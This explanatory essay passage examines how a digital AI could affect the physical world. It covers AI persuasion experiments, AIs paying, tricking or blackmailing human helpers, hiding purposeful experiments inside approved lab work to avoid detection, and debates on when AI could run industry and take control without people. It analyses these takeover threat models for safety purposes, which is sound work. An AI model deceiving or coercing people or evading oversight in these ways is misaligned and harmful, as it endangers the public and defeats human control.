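A persuader also gets quick feedback, because the other person replies. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in experiments that included nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had three weeks to prepare.

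The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but those debaters still trailed it by about four points.

Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

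The AI's advantage might therefore shrink in speech, where nobody can deliver 294 words at once. But a model that only matches elite debaters could still talk to thousands of people at the same time.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. By this measure the AI was about three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, which is probably not how they usually raise money.

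Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and giving away a few pence is a small decision. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether an AI could talk somebody into a crime or months of unexplained laboratory work. However, some harms don't require a lasting change of mind. A fraud works if the victim believes it long enough to send the money, although a bank or relative may still step in.

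### Hired and deceived helpers

An AI could pay or persuade people to do physical work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for safe robotics, write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". This is true of most physical work, but digital AI could also act through machines that are already online.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't consider this much of a limitation. A page on the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, argues that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people. The page compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It also mentions language models that organised a storytelling event, and one that accidentally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't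 exist.

These examples show that people act on what a model writes, but attending a parade takes no skill. A crime boss in prison has associates who already know him and may fear him. An AI would have to recruit strangers, although it could approach far more people than a crime boss could.

If other people have already worked out a process, the helpers don't need to discover anything new. They may still need practice, as the laser builders in Collins's study did, and an AI that can't see the work depends on them to report what went wrong. Skilled professionals would need less guidance but would be more likely to recognise a dangerous project. Suppliers might notice too. But somebody who does one ordinary-looking part of a project may have no reason to be suspicious. Each extra helper adds a chance of exposure, as sceptics point out, which makes the plan riskier for the AI but doesn't rule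 it out.

### When the user supplies the goal and the hands

An AI doesn't need to trick anybody if its user already wants to cause harm. The user supplies the goal, the equipment and the physical work, while the model supplies knowledge and helps when something fails. Even if P3 is true of the model, that may make no difference, because the user and the model together can act.

This arrangement can be effective, as the GPT-3.5 battery project and the Red Queen Bio experiments showed. Limiting an AI to giving advice reduces the danger that it will act on its own aims, but does much less to prevent harm by a user with harmful aims.

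How much a model helps depends on what the user lacks. A specialist may already know everything in its answers, while a beginner, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests, may be unable to follow good advice. The benefit is probably greatest for people who have laboratory skills and equipment but lack expertise in one part of the project. They can also report each failure to the model and ask what to change, which gives it physical feedback it couldn't get by itself.

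The developer can intervene here by training the model to refuse or by monitoring conversations for signs of a dangerous project. Suppliers and colleagues may also notice the project. With an open model, the developer can't monitor use, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse.

### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies distinguish between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new ones. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a new or tightly regulated biological threat without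 human intervention. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its leading models as High as a precaution.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

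Anthropic's assessment fits the revised P2. Reproducing a known weapon mainly requires existing knowledge, materials and skill, whereas developing a new one would probably also require new experiments. Well-resourced groups already have trained staff and laboratories, so a model that only gives advice may be enough for them. The trial with beginners provides little evidence about these groups.

The input-output argument leaves out models that are connected to equipment. OpenAI has a rule for this case, which treats a model that can run the whole process through machines as a serious danger, even if the weapon isn't new.

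These are the companies' judgments of their own products. Nobody can safely check them by asking people to build a weapon, so evaluators use harmless substitutes and expert opinion. Their assessments could overstate or understate the risk, but they don't support the idea that a model is harmless because it only produces text.

### Whether experiments would expose an AI

New physical technology usually takes experiments, and some people find this reassuring because experiments are slow and hard to hide. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to get even entirely new technology right the first time. He therefore rejects the view that an AI would need so many experiments that people would have "many opportunities to notice what it's doing and stop it".

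One reader replied that software already helps researchers choose promising drugs, yet most of those drugs still fail, usually in tests on rats and mice. Another thought the real disagreement was whether a superintelligence would do 500 years of research in five weeks or in 50 years. The final technology might be the same, but people would have much longer to respond if it took 50 years.

The number of experiments also affects the risk of exposure. Suppose each experiment has an independent 2% chance of revealing its purpose to somebody who could stop the project. The chance that nobody finds out is then:

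| Experiments | Chance that nobody finds out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 40 | 45% |
| 400 | 0.03% |

The 2% is only an illustration, and the real probabilities wouldn't be independent, since staff who saw nothing odd in the first ten experiments would probably accept the eleventh. But better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed, as in the example of the 1,024 cathode recipes. The most capable systems would therefore give people the fewest chances to catch them, which weakens the sceptics' argument for the systems where it matters most.

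Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This is more plausible for a project that existing laboratories could handle than for something like diamondoid nanotechnology, which would first require somebody to develop and install special equipment. That would probably take years and involve many people.

An AI might not need to hide its experiments. Companies already let models direct laboratory work, and a model that ran a drug company's research would have the company's approval. The Ginkgo project tested far more mixtures than a person could examine one by one. Watching the robots would do little to help people find a few mixtures chosen for a different purpose, unless somebody also understood why the model had chosen each one. The sceptics' argument therefore holds only if people understand the experiments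 and have the authority to stop them.

A third reader of Ruthenis's essay doubted that many serious optimists rely on the slowness of experiments to make a vastly superhuman AI safe. The reader thought these optimists expect people to deal first with systems only somewhat more powerful than humans, and to learn from them. That argument would still apply if experiments turned out to be quick.

### Running an industry without people

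AI systems also depend on power stations, chip factories and mines, which people operate and repair. In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need physical trial and error for as long as it existed, because machines wear out in unexpected ways and raw materials run short.

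An AI that intends to survive would need robots or some other replacement for human labour before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would also bring about its own end. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world earlier, while they still needed people for important physical work. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that an AI could use human factories, laboratories and computers until it had built its own.

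In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about how soon AI could do without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Lee's main concern is that robots need to be cheap, durable and easy to repair as well as capable. Six years before the discussion, he had seen a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it still hadn't. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, often in remote places such as mines. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

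Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the skills that limit chip production, and that future systems may learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trying them. She thinks robots' software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she expects AI to take over AI research first and then produce systems that need far less data to learn physical skills. Her forecast depends on a large improvement in sample efficiency, which scaling alone may not provide.

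People could also do the physical work under an AI's direction. Lee accepts that an AI might run a society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions given through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra finds it plausible that an AI with millions of robots might need only thousands of people.

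Mines and chip factories are impossible to hide, but companies would automate them openly to make money, so people might see no reason to intervene. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people the AI industry couldn't run without. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI would need to coerce or win over only a small group to keep itself running.
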